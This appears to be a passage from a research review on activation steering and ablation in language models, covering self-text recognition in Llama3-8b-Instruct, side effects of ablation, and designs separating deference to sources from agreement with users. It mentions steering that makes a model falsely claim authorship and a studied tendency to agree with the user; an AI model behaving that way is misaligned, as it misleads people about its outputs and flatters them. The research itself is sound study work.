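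*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) identifies a direction in the model's activations by comparing cases where it correctly recognised its own text with cases where it correctly said that a person's text was not its own. Removing this direction made the model much less likely to claim that it had written a text, and adding it could make the model claim any text, including one by a person. Changing the activations only for the text, not for the answer, also affected whether the model claimed authorship, which suggests that the direction does more than select the word "yes". But the experiment mainly measured explicit claims of authorship, and the base model could not do the task.

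Removing a direction can also damage other abilities. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) studies how a model's earlier answers influence its next one. Ablating a single direction removed at least 86% of this influence in all 19 instruction-tuned models tested. The ablation also changed how strongly the models preferred "yes" or "no" to questions asked on their own. In two Qwen3 models, this change was about as large as their usual confidence. Researchers who removed an author's politics from a model and then asked it yes-or-no questions about policy could mistake this kind of damage for a change of outlook.

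*Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) offers a useful design for avoiding that mistake. It finds one direction for deference to a cited source and another for agreement with the user, then tests the removal of each on prompts that cite a source and on prompts in which the user states a view. If the directions are specific, removing the source direction should have a larger effect on the first kind of prompt, and removing the user direction should have a larger effect on the second. As a further control, the paper also removes a direction for the assistant.

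A political version of the test could use unsigned articles by liberal and conservative writers, with one direction identified for the author's politics and another for the article's topic. The model would continue each article on a subject the article never mentioned, with one of the two directions removed. If the model relies on author inference, removing the author direction should make the continuations of liberal and conservative articles more alike, and removing the topic direction should have much less effect.
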